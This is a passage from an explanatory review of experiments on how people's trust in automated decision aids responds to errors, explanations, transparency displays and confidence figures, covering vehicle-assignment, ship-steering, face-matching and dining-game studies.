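If the sequence repeats many times, the unbiased estimate ends up moving between about 78 and 82. The biased one sinks until it moves between about 63 and 69, well below the aid's true reliability. It stops sinking because each error costs less as the estimate falls, while each success adds more. If errors weigh k times as much as successes and the aid's reliability is r, the estimate settles around

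100 × r / [r + k(1 − r)]

Participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment ended with average trust scores of 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The scale ran from no trust to complete trust, so a score of 74 does not mean that a participant expected 74% of the answers to be correct. Forty trials may also be too few for trust to settle. If the scores were settled estimates of reliability, errors would have counted between 1.4 and 2 times as much as successes.

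*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) used a more suitable measure. It reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an aid and, after each answer, estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct. The model that fitted best overall combined a slow delta rule with a fast one. It normally uses the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart.

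Such a model can produce sudden drops without any built-in bias against errors. In the group whose aid was right 75% of the time throughout, the averages were 0.01 for the slow fraction, 0.44 for the fast fraction and 31 points for the gap needed for a switch. If a user with these values starts with an estimate of 75%, one error cuts the fast estimate to 42% but leaves the slow one at 74%. That gap is large enough for the user to switch to the fast estimate. If the next answer is correct, the gap narrows and the user returns to about 75%. Had the first answer been correct, the user's estimate would have changed by less than one point.

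This is only an illustration, because people differed widely. In one group, the aid became only slightly less reliable for a while. A model in which people learn nothing from experience best fitted 47% of the students in that group whom the analysis could classify.

If people react strongly to recent answers, the timing of errors should matter as well as their frequency. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues showed 364 people 14 images that a classifier had labelled. Most groups saw one harmless image flagged as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust depended on the timing and severity of that error, even though the number of errors was the same. The earlier robot experiments they review gave conflicting results on whether early or late errors do more harm.

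The label given to a system can affect how people react to its errors. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* reports an experiment on financial predictions in which average trust after a mistake was 67 for a system described as AI and 63 for one described as an algorithm. The gap remained after controlling for trust before the mistake.

### A case where successes count for more

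In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found a clear exception to the rule that errors affect trust more than correct answers do. Their 200 participants each judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was correct. The AI's task was to name the more common colour among moving dots, and it displayed its confidence with each answer. The colours were equally common, so participants could learn only from the displayed confidence and the feedback after each judgement.

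The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence was too high in one group and too low in another. Li and Steyvers fitted a version of the delta rule with separate learning rates for correct and incorrect answers. Each rate multiplies the gap between what a person expected and what happened, so comparing the two rates shows whether errors affect trust more than their surprise alone would explain.

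With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for general trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers, so correct answers had more than three times as much weight. The two rates were closer when the AI's displayed confidence roughly matched its accuracy. People seem to have learned most from answers that showed how the AI misjudged its confidence, such as a correct answer given with low confidence.

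This is strong evidence against the claim that errors always weigh more, but the experiment differed from ordinary use. Participants had no judgement of their own to compare with the AI's, and an error cost them only a one-cent bonus. Li and Steyvers also inferred trust from participants' predictions rather than asking for ratings. Errors may still weigh more when people rate their trust in an aid that usually succeeds.

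The participants also learned to use the AI's displayed confidence to decide which answers to doubt. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its incorrect answers in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted only 19% of its incorrect answers and 92% of its correct ones. In another group, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern well.

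This kind of learning requires feedback. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes an experiment and suggests that people who start with a very faulty aid may stop checking it and, like operators who switch to manual control, miss any improvement.

### Why an explanation can restore trust

Early errors damage trust more when users have high expectations of an aid. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, while an automated aid gave its own verdict. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and were more willing to use it.

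The explanation probably worked by changing what students inferred from an error. An error without a known cause could happen on any slide, so it gives them reason to doubt every verdict. If they learn that the aid sometimes mistakes a person-shaped shadow for a soldier, a false alarm on a slide full of shadows gives them little reason to doubt the aid on open ground. The false alarm is also less surprising, so by the delta rule it reduces their trust less.

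But students can't work out how often an aid is wrong just from knowing why it makes errors. The same explanation could be true of an aid that is right on 95% of slides and of one that is right on 60%. It makes errors understandable in both cases, so it can raise trust in both. To judge whether an aid deserves that trust, students would also need its record, or enough feedback to work it out.

Explanations may do less to restore trust after repeated errors. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes a study of robots that made mistakes while working with people. After three mistakes, explanations, apologies, denials and promises all failed to restore trust fully.

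An explanation that restores a user's trust also improves her discrimination if she can see the shadows, because she can then reject alarms on those slides and accept the others. If she can't see them, she simply follows more of the advice, correct and incorrect alike, which helps her only if the aid is right more often than not.

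## A vehicle-assignment aid that is right 65% or 90% of the time

Telling users beforehand why an aid makes mistakes prepares them for certain kinds of error. Displaying the aid's reasoning with every recommendation could help more, because users could then check each one for errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a display helps people who have good reason to doubt an aid.

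The 193 participants were students and other volunteers in Western Australia. In each of 120 simulated missions, they chose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from an aid called the Recommender. For about half the participants, the aid was right on 65% of missions, and for the rest it was right on 90%. Within each group, some participants saw part of the aid's reasoning and others saw more of it.

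### One mission, step by step

A map showed the two vehicles, which could be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats, and the area to search. It listed each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and a score for how easily others could detect it. Lower numbers were better on all three measures, but the measures had different weights on each mission. The map also showed four hazards, such as thunderstorms, each of which raised or lowered one measure by a stated amount. A hazard mattered only if it lay on a vehicle's path.

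In this invented mission, a storm on the aircraft's path adds 14 minutes to its travel time:

| Measure | Weight | Ground vehicle | Aircraft, ignoring the storm | Aircraft, counting the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to the search area | 20% | 30 | 24 | 38 |
| Ease of detection | 40% | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Fuel use | 40% | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The storm makes the ground vehicle the right choice because it is better on time and fuel, which together carry 60% of the weight. Without the storm, the aircraft would be better on time and detection, which also carry 60%.

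The Recommender made the same calculations, then presented its choice as Plan A and the other vehicle as Plan B. It could miss a hazard or miscalculate the hazard's effect. If it missed the storm, it would wrongly recommend the aircraft. If it added 10 minutes instead of 14, its information would be inaccurate, but it would still correctly recommend the ground vehicle.

Participants had up to 60 seconds to click one of three buttons: Plan A with accurate information, Plan A with inaccurate information, or Plan B with inaccurate information. They then rated their confidence and learned whether the plan and the information had been right.

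Participants scored a "hit" only if they accepted Plan A when it was right and also correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who chose the ground vehicle but overlooked the four missing minutes did not score a hit. For a correct rejection, participants only had to choose Plan B when Plan A was wrong. Gegoff and colleagues likewise counted the aid as reliable on a mission only if both its plan and its information were right, so the "65%" aid could recommend the right vehicle on more than 65% of missions.

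Both displays had bars for the aid's final scores and a table showing which vehicle it rated better on each measure. The fuller display also showed the original scores, the amount the aid added or subtracted for each hazard, and a symbol for every hazard it counted. A participant with the partial display could catch the missed storm only by adding 14 to 24 and comparing the result with the bar, while one with the fuller display could see that the storm's symbol was missing.

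### What lower reliability cost

Trust in the 65% aid averaged 2.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.14 for the 90% aid. Correct decisions took 17.2 seconds with the 65% aid and 14.3 seconds with the 90% aid. Participants did not report a significantly higher workload with the 65% aid.

Participants may have doubted the aid because of the errors they saw in the feedback after each mission, or because of the instructions, which had told one group to expect errors fairly often and the other to expect them only occasionally. The experiment can't show how much of the difference in trust came from each.

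Lower reliability reduced hits only among people who saw the partial display. With the 65% aid, they scored hits on roughly 83% of the missions where Plan A was right, compared with 93% with the 90% aid, as inferred from the published averages and effect size. With the fuller display, hits averaged 94%, and reliability made no significant difference. The results were similar when Gegoff and colleagues analysed only the 90 missions that were identical for both reliability groups, so differences in the missions don't explain them.

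Gegoff and colleagues describe the lost hits as disuse, but this is only partly justified. The hit rate falls when participants reject good advice, but it also falls when they accept the right plan while wrongly suspecting its information, which does no harm to the mission.

### What the fuller display changed

The fuller display cut the time taken to make correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and lowered reported workload from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the symbols and bars, since earlier experiments that used mostly text found no such reductions.

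It did not raise trust. People with the 65% aid still distrusted it, but they scored about as many hits as people with the 90% aid. This fits Lee and See's distinction between general and specific doubt. Participants distrusted the aid overall, but they could see whether it had made a mistake on a particular mission, so they no longer had to rely on their general distrust to decide whether to follow it.

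However, the time saving depends on which displays are compared. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that included a group who saw none of the system's calculations. That group took 14.2 seconds to make correct decisions, compared with 19.9 seconds for the group with the partial display and 15.7 for the group with the fuller one. The partial display seems to have slowed people down because it gave them something to check but didn't make checking easy.

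### Why users of the better aid missed more of its errors

Among people who saw the fuller display, those with the 65% aid rejected 76% of wrong plans, while those with the 90% aid rejected 65%. With the partial display, people with the 90% aid rejected 67%, which was not significantly different from the rate for people with the 65% aid. The fuller display therefore did not help users of the more accurate aid catch its wrong plans, though it may have helped users of the less accurate aid, who had more reason to look for errors.

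Gegoff and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that people checked the more reliable aid less, as the chemical-plant students did when most alarms were true. Someone who checked the 90% aid on every mission would find an error only one time in ten, compared with more than one in three for the 65% aid. Correct decisions were fastest among people who had both the better aid and the fuller display, which supports this explanation.

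Gegoff and colleagues averaged the times for correct decisions only, so those times do not show how long people looked at the display before accepting a wrong plan, which are the most important cases. Some participants may have studied the reasoning without understanding it. Eye-tracking could show whether someone who accepted the aircraft had looked at the bar with the missing storm symbol. Gegoff and colleagues also suggest covering parts of the display until the participant chooses to uncover them.

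A third possibility is that a user of the 90% aid looks at the reasoning and still leans towards the recommendation. *Automated decision aids* (2022) reports that people treated low-reliability aids mainly as advisers, but used advice from high-reliability aids directly as evidence in their decisions. This direct influence tended to be stronger the more a person trusted the aid.

The difference between 65% and 76% is uncertain. Its reported p-value of 0.02 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The broader test of whether the effect of reliability depended on the display was not significant (p = 0.12). Each user of the 90% aid saw at most 12 wrong plans, so individual scores were imprecise.

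### Later experiments with the same task

The 2023 experiment had no unaided comparison, so it could not show whether people did better with either aid than without one. The 2025 follow-up partly filled this gap by having its 142 students do half of their 120 missions with recommendations and half without. They chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without. The recommendations were right on 82.5% of missions, so the students did better with the aid than the aid would have done alone.

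Doubting the aid was worthwhile in the vehicle task because the map contained everything people needed to check a recommendation. They were also good at the task themselves and got feedback on every mission. In the used-car experiment, by contrast, people would have scored higher by always agreeing with the AI.

Gegoff and colleagues also wondered whether people would examine the system's calculations more carefully if it made no recommendation. They did, but only slightly. They correctly judged whether the information was accurate on 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. Displaying the calculations improved people's choice of vehicle only when the system also made a recommendation. In this experiment, displaying the calculations did raise trust, from 2.14 to 2.57.

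In another follow-up from the laboratory, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants could choose when to see the aid's fuller reasoning. Across two experiments with 161 students and an aid that was right 80% of the time, participants opened the reasoning on only 41% of missions, and 33 never opened it, although it appeared immediately and there was no penalty for opening it. In the first experiment, they opened it more often on missions they considered difficult, but not on missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

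These experiments defined a hit more simply, as accepting the right plan. In the first, the hit rate rose from 88% when people had little of the reasoning to 92% when they always had the fuller version. Fuller reasoning can therefore reduce disuse in the strict sense.

Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six of the laboratory's experiments with this task. On average, fuller reasoning from the aid led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster, report a lower workload and trust the aid more. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid, and it did not help them reject more incorrect advice. Discrimination, as defined here, still improved because people followed more correct advice without a matching rise in misuse. But fuller reasoning would be of little help to a designer whose main worry is misuse.

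Simply urging people to be careful seems to achieve less. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their use of the advice, but fuller reasoning did. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that displaying the aid's confidence did not help either.

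Checking also takes time that operators may not have. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared decisions made under 12-second and 25-second limits. People used the advice less accurately under the 12-second limit. Showing more of the aid's reasoning helped in general, but it did not offset the harm from time pressure.

### When the aid is no better than a coin toss

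Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, tested aid reliability in a much simpler task and included a full unaided comparison. Thirty-six students in Taiwan sorted shapes into circles and ellipses, some easy to tell apart and some difficult. In separate sessions, they worked alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, or with one that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

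Zhang and colleagues measured efficiency by comparing how quickly responses built up with and without an aid. If F(t) is the share of responses that people have made by time t, the measure is

C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid / ln F(t) with the aid

The aid speeds people up when C is above 1 and slows them down when C is below 1. For example, if people make 50% of their responses within 0.6 seconds when working alone and 60% with the aid, C is 0.69/0.51, or about 1.36.

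People were about as efficient with correct suggestions as when working alone, but wrong suggestions made them less efficient on easy shapes. Aided decisions were more efficient on difficult shapes than on easy ones, which makes sense because people need less help with easy shapes. Participants took longer to respond correctly with the worthless aid than alone, although they could have ignored it. Doubting an aid can therefore slow people down even when they would be right to disregard it completely.

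The accuracy results resemble the asymmetry in the vehicle task. People made significantly more mistakes when the 82% aid was wrong than when it was right, but whether the 50% aid was right made no significant difference. The better aid's errors probably did more harm than the experiment shows, because Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who scored below 50% on difficult shapes when that aid was wrong, and who may have followed it most blindly.

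In a second experiment, trials with each aid and trials without one came in random order within each session. Wrong suggestions from either aid now reduced efficiency, for both easy and difficult shapes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people had trouble keeping track of which aid was reliable. In workplaces with several aids, a user's doubts about one may therefore affect how she treats another.

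### How far the benefits of transparency extend

Experiments on other tasks support some of the laboratory's findings. In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined results from many such experiments and found that transparency improves accuracy, speed and situational awareness. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) describe the accuracy benefit as large and the speed benefit as medium.

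Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, gives effect sizes from the meta-analysis showing that transparency reduced errors less when the automation failed (0.44) than in routine work (1.02). Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, especially during failures (0.92, compared with 0.22 in routine work). In the vehicle experiments, fuller reasoning also helped people accept good advice much more than it helped them catch bad advice.

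Other reviews are less favourable. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an earlier review of five experiments in which more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

One reason for the disagreement may be that "transparency" covers both displays that reveal errors and displays that cannot. In Short's first experiment, about 200 students decided whether to close a school because of snow, using forecasts that were right 70% or 90% of the time. Some forecasts came with the weather data behind them. These data agreed with the forecast even when it turned out to be wrong, so students could not use them to spot a bad one. Students trusted the forecasts with data more when they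 first saw them, but made less accurate decisions with them. The forecasts with and without data covered different snowfalls, which may explain part of the difference. In the vehicle task, by contrast, participants could find the aid's mistake by comparing its reasoning with the map.

That comparison might also affect situational awareness, which the vehicle experiments did not measure. Users have to look at the map again to check for a missing storm symbol, but a display that does the calculations for them could also lead them to look at it less. A SAGAT test on hazard locations would be most informative with experienced operators handling several vehicles at once, since the participants in these experiments were novices who handled one mission at a time.

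## A ship-steering aid whose advice people half follow

A navigator trying to avoid another ship cannot check an aid's advice as easily as participants in the vehicle task could, because the best turn depends on where both ships will be later, which neither she nor the aid can predict with certainty. The advice may also contradict the rules she has learned about which way to turn. Pharmer and colleagues studied how people handle such advice in two online experiments with psychology students, 72 in the first and 56 in the second.

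### One encounter, step by step

Each student steered a ship on the left of the screen while another ship approached from the right. The ships could be crossing, meeting or travelling in roughly the same direction, and some paths curved, which made it hard to predict how close they would come. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade advised turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side, or no turn. She could not change speed or correct her course afterwards. The simulation ran for another six seconds and then displayed her score.

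Students had learned two international rules for avoiding collisions. The ship approaching from the left must manoeuvre and should pass behind the other ship, which holds its course. For the student, that meant turning right.

Caskade compared the two turns on three criteria. For safety, it favoured the turn with the larger miss distance, the gap between the ships at their closest point. For efficiency, it favoured staying near the original heading. It also favoured right turns, because they follow the rules of the road. Caskade gave each turn a penalty between 0 and 1 on each criterion and recommended the turn with the lower total.

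Suppose a left turn has penalties of 0.1 for safety, 0.2 for efficiency and 1 for breaking the rule, while a right turn has 0.8, 0.7 and 0. The totals are 1.3 and 1.5, so Caskade advises turning left. Students knew the three criteria but not the formula, and they knew that Caskade was reliable but imperfect.

### Doubt that barely discriminated

In the first experiment, 32 of the 40 encounters required a turn. Caskade advised the wrong turn in four of them, so its turn advice was 87.5% reliable. In the other eight encounters it correctly advised staying on course.

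Students followed 72% of the correct turn advice and 68% of the wrong turn advice, which was not a statistically significant difference. They often doubted the aid, but this hardly helped them identify its errors. At this reliability, doubt improves accuracy only if people reject wrong advice at more than seven times the rate of correct advice. The students' ratio was about 1.1. They chose the better turn in at most 67% of the encounters that required a turn, about 20 percentage points less than if they had always followed the advice. The figure for wrong advice is imprecise because each student saw only four errors.

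Students also passed closer to the other ship when they rejected correct advice to turn. The miss distance averaged 32.1 pixels on the screen, compared with 60.7 when they followed the advice. Students decided for themselves when to reject advice, so some of this gap may reflect harder encounters or weaker navigators. A larger distance is not always better. Students who ignored correct advice to stay on course passed the other ship at 69 pixels instead of 33, but they had made an unnecessary turn.

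### When the advice breaks a rule

Students treated correct advice very differently depending on whether it fitted the rule they had learned:

| Correct turn advice, first experiment | Left turn (breaks the rule) | Right turn (follows the rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice students followed | 61% | 82% |
| Miss distance when they followed it | 50.9 pixels | 63.2 pixels |
| Miss distance when they rejected it | 42.7 pixels | 24.3 pixels |

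This doubt was specific, but it was based on the wrong feature of the advice. All the advice in the table was correct, so breaking the rule was no reason to reject it. The students' doubts about left turns did fairly little harm, though, since rejecting that advice went with a loss of only eight pixels, compared with 39 for right turns. Some of the advantage of the left turns may have been in efficiency, which miss distance does not measure.

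The same doubt could be prudent at sea, where other ships have crews, unlike in a simulation. Navigators follow the rules partly so that each crew can predict what the other will do, and an unexpected left turn may confuse an officer trying to avoid the ship.

Pharmer and colleagues believe that they reduced this resistance by building the rule into Caskade and telling students so. Students who know that an aid takes a rule into account have less reason to see advice that breaks the rule as an oversight. The researchers compare their results with *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), in which people also preferred advice that fitted the rules, even when it was somewhat less safe. Compliance with correct left-turn advice rose from 48% in the earlier work to 61%, while compliance with wrong advice fell from 85% to 68%. Taken at face value,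 these changes mean that the students were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

The comparison is shaky, however, because the two experiments used different students, and the scoring changed along with the aid and the instructions. In their introduction, Pharmer and colleagues also give the earlier compliance rate for left-turn advice as 63%, which would mean there was no increase. According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, the aid in its second experiment already took the rules into account. Pharmer and colleagues report an improvement in safety when they discuss the first experiment, but conclude at the end of the paper that miss distances were no better than before.

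### A confidence figure that changed nothing measurable

In the second experiment, Caskade gave correct turn advice in 24 (75%) of the 32 encounters that needed a turn. Its errors came in the harder encounters, where turning left or right would leave nearly the same distance between the ships. Half the students saw a percentage beside each recommendation. The instructions described this percentage as Caskade's confidence that it had found the best manoeuvre.

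| Difficulty | Encounters | Correct advice | Confidence displayed | Advice students followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 58% | 65–69% | 64.3% |

Students who saw the percentage followed 75% of the turn advice, and those who did not followed 72%. The two groups did not differ significantly in compliance, trust or miss distance. In a Bayesian test, the compliance data were about three times as likely if the display had no effect as if it had one. The evidence on wrong advice alone is weaker. Students with the display followed more of the wrong advice, 61% compared with 51%, but the difference was not significant.

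One likely reason is that the displayed confidence varied much less than the aid's reliability. A student who saw 77% in an easy encounter could not know that such advice was always right, and the 67% shown in hard encounters was too high, since that advice was right only 58% of the time. Even 58% is better than a coin toss, so a student with no opinion of her own should follow the advice every time. Unlike the fuller display in the vehicle task, a confidence figure does not reveal the aid's mistake, so it helps only if she has her own judgement to compare with the advice and some idea of how good that judgement is.

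### Harder problems, less compliance

Difficulty can affect compliance in two opposing ways. People need more help with hard problems, and they may keep using an aid even when they would do better alone, which Wickens and Dixon compare to clinging to a concrete life preserver. But aids also tend to make more mistakes on hard problems, and users who notice those mistakes may trust and follow the aid less.

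Compliance fell from 80.6% in easy encounters to 64.3% in hard ones, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to follow the advice more when they needed more help. The drop between medium and hard encounters remained when the researchers looked only at correct advice, so it did not come just from students catching errors. The researchers infer that students learned from their scores that Caskade did worse on hard problems and trusted it less there. That is plausible, but students rated their trust only once, at the end, so the experiment could not show trust falling as problems became harder. Pharmer and colleagues also suggest that students were overconfident about hard problems.

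A simpler possibility is that students were solving the problems themselves. Compliance here means choosing the turn that Caskade advised, and a student may do that without paying any attention to the advice. If she solved 80% of the easy problems on her own, she would agree with Caskade 80% of the time, because it was always right on those problems. If she solved 60% of the hard ones, and her errors were unrelated to Caskade's, she would agree with it only about 52% of the time. Compliance would fall with difficulty even though the advice had no influence on her. The experiment had no group working unaided, so it cannot distinguish students who followed the advice from students who reached the same answer on their own.

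The drop brought compliance close to the aid's reliability in medium and hard encounters. Compliance fell furthest below reliability in easy encounters, where students rejected almost a fifth of the advice even though all of it was correct. Matching compliance to a system's reliability, which researchers call probability matching, is a poor policy if people don't know which advice to reject. When 73% of the advice is correct, someone who follows a random 73% of it chooses correctly 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), while someone who always follows it is right 73% of the time.

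Other experiments suggest that people can rely more on advice when a task is harder, provided the advice does not get worse. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports three experiments in which people gave algorithmic advice more weight on difficult questions than on easy ones, even after the analysis controlled for the quality of the advice. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, let people choose whether to use automation. Her first experiment had two levels of difficulty, and use did not differ between them. Her second had four, and use differed between the easiest and the hardest, so people may respond to difficulty only when the contrast is large enough to notice.

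### Catching errors without steering more safely

Students in the second experiment picked out some of Caskade's errors. They followed 75.3% of the correct turn advice and, according to the paper's text, 56.6% of the wrong advice, a significant difference. But a table in the paper lists lower rates for wrong advice, 45.9% for left turns and 53.8% for right turns, and no average of these two can reach 56.6%. By any of these figures, students rejected wrong advice at roughly twice the rate of correct advice. They needed to reject it at three times the rate to do better than following all the advice.

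Students followed wrong advice less often than right advice partly because all the errors were in medium and hard encounters, where they followed less advice, right or wrong. If they had followed right and wrong advice equally often at each level of difficulty, the rates in the table above would still give a gap of about six percentage points. The gap reported in the text was about 19 points, so students probably noticed something about the errors themselves.

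It is unclear whether noticing the aid's errors helped. Students who followed the wrong advice passed the other ship at 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. This may be because Caskade's advice counted as wrong when it failed on the three criteria combined, so a wrong turn could still be safe. The students who rejected the advice may also have been worse navigators. Pharmer and colleagues offer no explanation, and elsewhere they report that the aid's errors had no significant effect on miss distance. These figures therefore do not show whether doubt prevented or caused collisions.

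### What a trust rating predicts

After the first experiment, students rated on a ten-point scale how much they had trusted Caskade to give accurate advice. The correlation between this rating and how often they followed the advice was 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 20% of the variation in compliance (0.45 squared). In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.59 among students who saw the confidence figure and 0.67 among those who did not.

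These values are high for this field. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust and dependence, a term that covers compliance, reliance and switching automation on. The average correlation across people was low. In an earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, it was 0.15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people. Patton's average includes the 0.45 from the first ship experiment, so the review and that experiment are not independent evidence.

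If trust and the amount of advice people follow both have bell-shaped distributions, the more trusting of two randomly chosen people will also follow more advice about 65% of the time at a correlation of 0.45, but only about 55% of the time at 0.15.

Trust is a weak guide to compliance partly because other things also affect what people do. Two students may trust Caskade equally, but one may override it because they are good at judging turns, while the other follows it because they have no better idea. Workload can also affect compliance. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 military aviators who did several simulated flight tasks at once. Trust ratings did not predict how much the aviators used the automation, but the aviators followed its prompts more when their workload was higher.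 With so few participants, the study could have missed a weak link between trust and use.

A single trust rating also doesn't show how compliance varies from one piece of advice to the next. The same students followed Caskade's correct right-turn advice 21 percentage points more often than its correct left-turn advice. They gave the rating at the end, so the correlation could partly reflect students coming to trust Caskade after following its advice and scoring well. People can also follow a system they consider unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated one AI assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed it on 61% of their final trials.

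Trust and compliance both usually rise when a system becomes more reliable, but Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A designer who sees trust collapse after a run of errors should therefore expect people's behaviour to change less than their trust.

Trust may be more closely related to where people look. In her dissertation, Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted automation more tended to watch it less. This fits the idea that doubt makes people more watchful, but the average comes from two experiments, with 35 and six participants. The ship experiments also did not measure situational awareness, which is different from watching the automation.

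### Distrust and the errors of a face-matching system

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) provides some evidence that people who distrust a system catch more of its errors than people who trust it, which would mean that trust affects compliance. The 160 American participants looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. They judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with a simulated face-recognition system that gave a verdict on each pair. The system was wrong on two of those 40, and participants knew that it was 95% accurate.

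Before using the system, 130 participants said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not. Those who distrusted it correctly judged an average of 1.33 of the two pairs it got wrong, compared with 1.06 for those who trusted it. The groups had done about equally well on similar pairs when working alone (1.57 and 1.55), so the wrong verdicts misled both groups, but the distrustful group less. The comparison was exploratory and only just significant (p = 0.044), and it rests on two pairs per person.

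Accuracy still improved less among people who did not trust the system, by a median of 6.25 percentage points compared with 10 among those who did. Across both groups, participants averaged 91.3% with the system's help, up from 82.2% alone but below the system's own 95%. These averages imply that a typical participant corrected about 1.1 of the system's two errors and overruled about 2.6 of its 38 correct verdicts. Eight people corrected both errors but cancelled the gain by overruling two correct verdicts.

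Fifteen participants got every pair right. People who matched or beat the system tended to be good at matching faces on their own, and those who trusted the system more were generally more accurate in the aided half. Carragher and colleagues suggest that the best results need both skill and trust, because a skilled person who distrusts the system will overrule too many of its correct answers, while a less skilled person who trusts it will miss its errors.

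The link with trust may not be general. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes a later experiment that used a real system's verdicts and found no evidence that people's trust in the system was related to their accuracy when using it. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" quickly became too ready to answer "match", so they missed more pairs that showed different people. This bias was smaller and slower to develop among people who saw the system's similarity score for the two faces. Unlike Caskade's confidence figure, the score affected people's decisions, perhaps because they could compare it with the faces.

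## A game adviser and the players who think they know better

People may ignore advice because they think highly of themselves, even if they have nothing against the adviser. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, studied this self-confidence in 529 people playing an online game. Their experiment is one of the few to measure trust, compliance, situational awareness and performance in the same people.

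### The dining game

Three diners eat out together many times and split every bill equally. Each orders either a hot dog or a lobster, which costs three times as much but is worth only twice as much. A diner's points for a meal are the value of her own dish divided by her share of the bill. Each participant played with two simulated co-diners:

| Co-diners' orders | Player's points for a hot dog | Player's points for a lobster |
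|---|---|---|
| Two hot dogs | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| One hot dog, one lobster | 12.0 | 17.1 |
| Two lobsters | 8.6 | 13.3 |

In any single round, ordering lobster earns a diner more points than ordering a hot dog, because the co-diners pay two thirds of the bill. But if everyone orders lobster, each diner gets 13.3 points, compared with 20 if everyone orders hot dogs. The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if they all do.

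Over many rounds, the best order depends on how the co-diners respond. They usually copied the player's previous order, but sometimes they answered a hot dog with a lobster (a betrayal) or a lobster with a hot dog (forgiveness). If each co-diner betrays 10% of the time and forgives 10% of the time, a player who always orders hot dogs averages 18.4 points a round, while one who always orders lobster averages 14.1. If the co-diners betray half the time, always ordering hot dogs averages only 13.1 points, and lobster is better.

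Players could work out these rates from a display of past orders. They played three games totalling 173 rounds. Lobster was the better order in the first game, where betrayal was common, and in the third, where the co-diners forgave almost everything. Hot dogs were slightly better in the second game.

### Twelve versions of an adviser

An adviser called the Dining Guru calculated which dish would earn more in future rounds. Its recommendation appeared only when a player moved the mouse over it, so the researchers knew who had looked. They told players that the adviser could be wrong and that they could ignore it.

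Each player had one of twelve versions of the adviser. Half the versions estimated the co-diners' rates automatically, while the other half gave no advice until the player had entered her own estimates with two sliders. Half of the twelve also explained the advice with a bar chart of the points each dish should earn. Depending on the version, the rates the adviser used were correct, off by up to 25 percentage points, or off by up to 50. With the largest errors, its recommendation flipped almost every round.

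The following figures come from a dissertation on the same experiment, Schaffer's *A Quantitative Investigation into the Design Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems* (2016):

| Share of rounds with the better order | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser without errors | 92.3% | 65.5% | 79.1% | 78.6% |
| Adviser with smaller errors | 75.2% | 62.8% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
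| Adviser with larger errors | 63.5% | 56.1% | 60.6% | 60.0% |
| Players | 70.7% | 46.5% | 62.4% | 59.1% |

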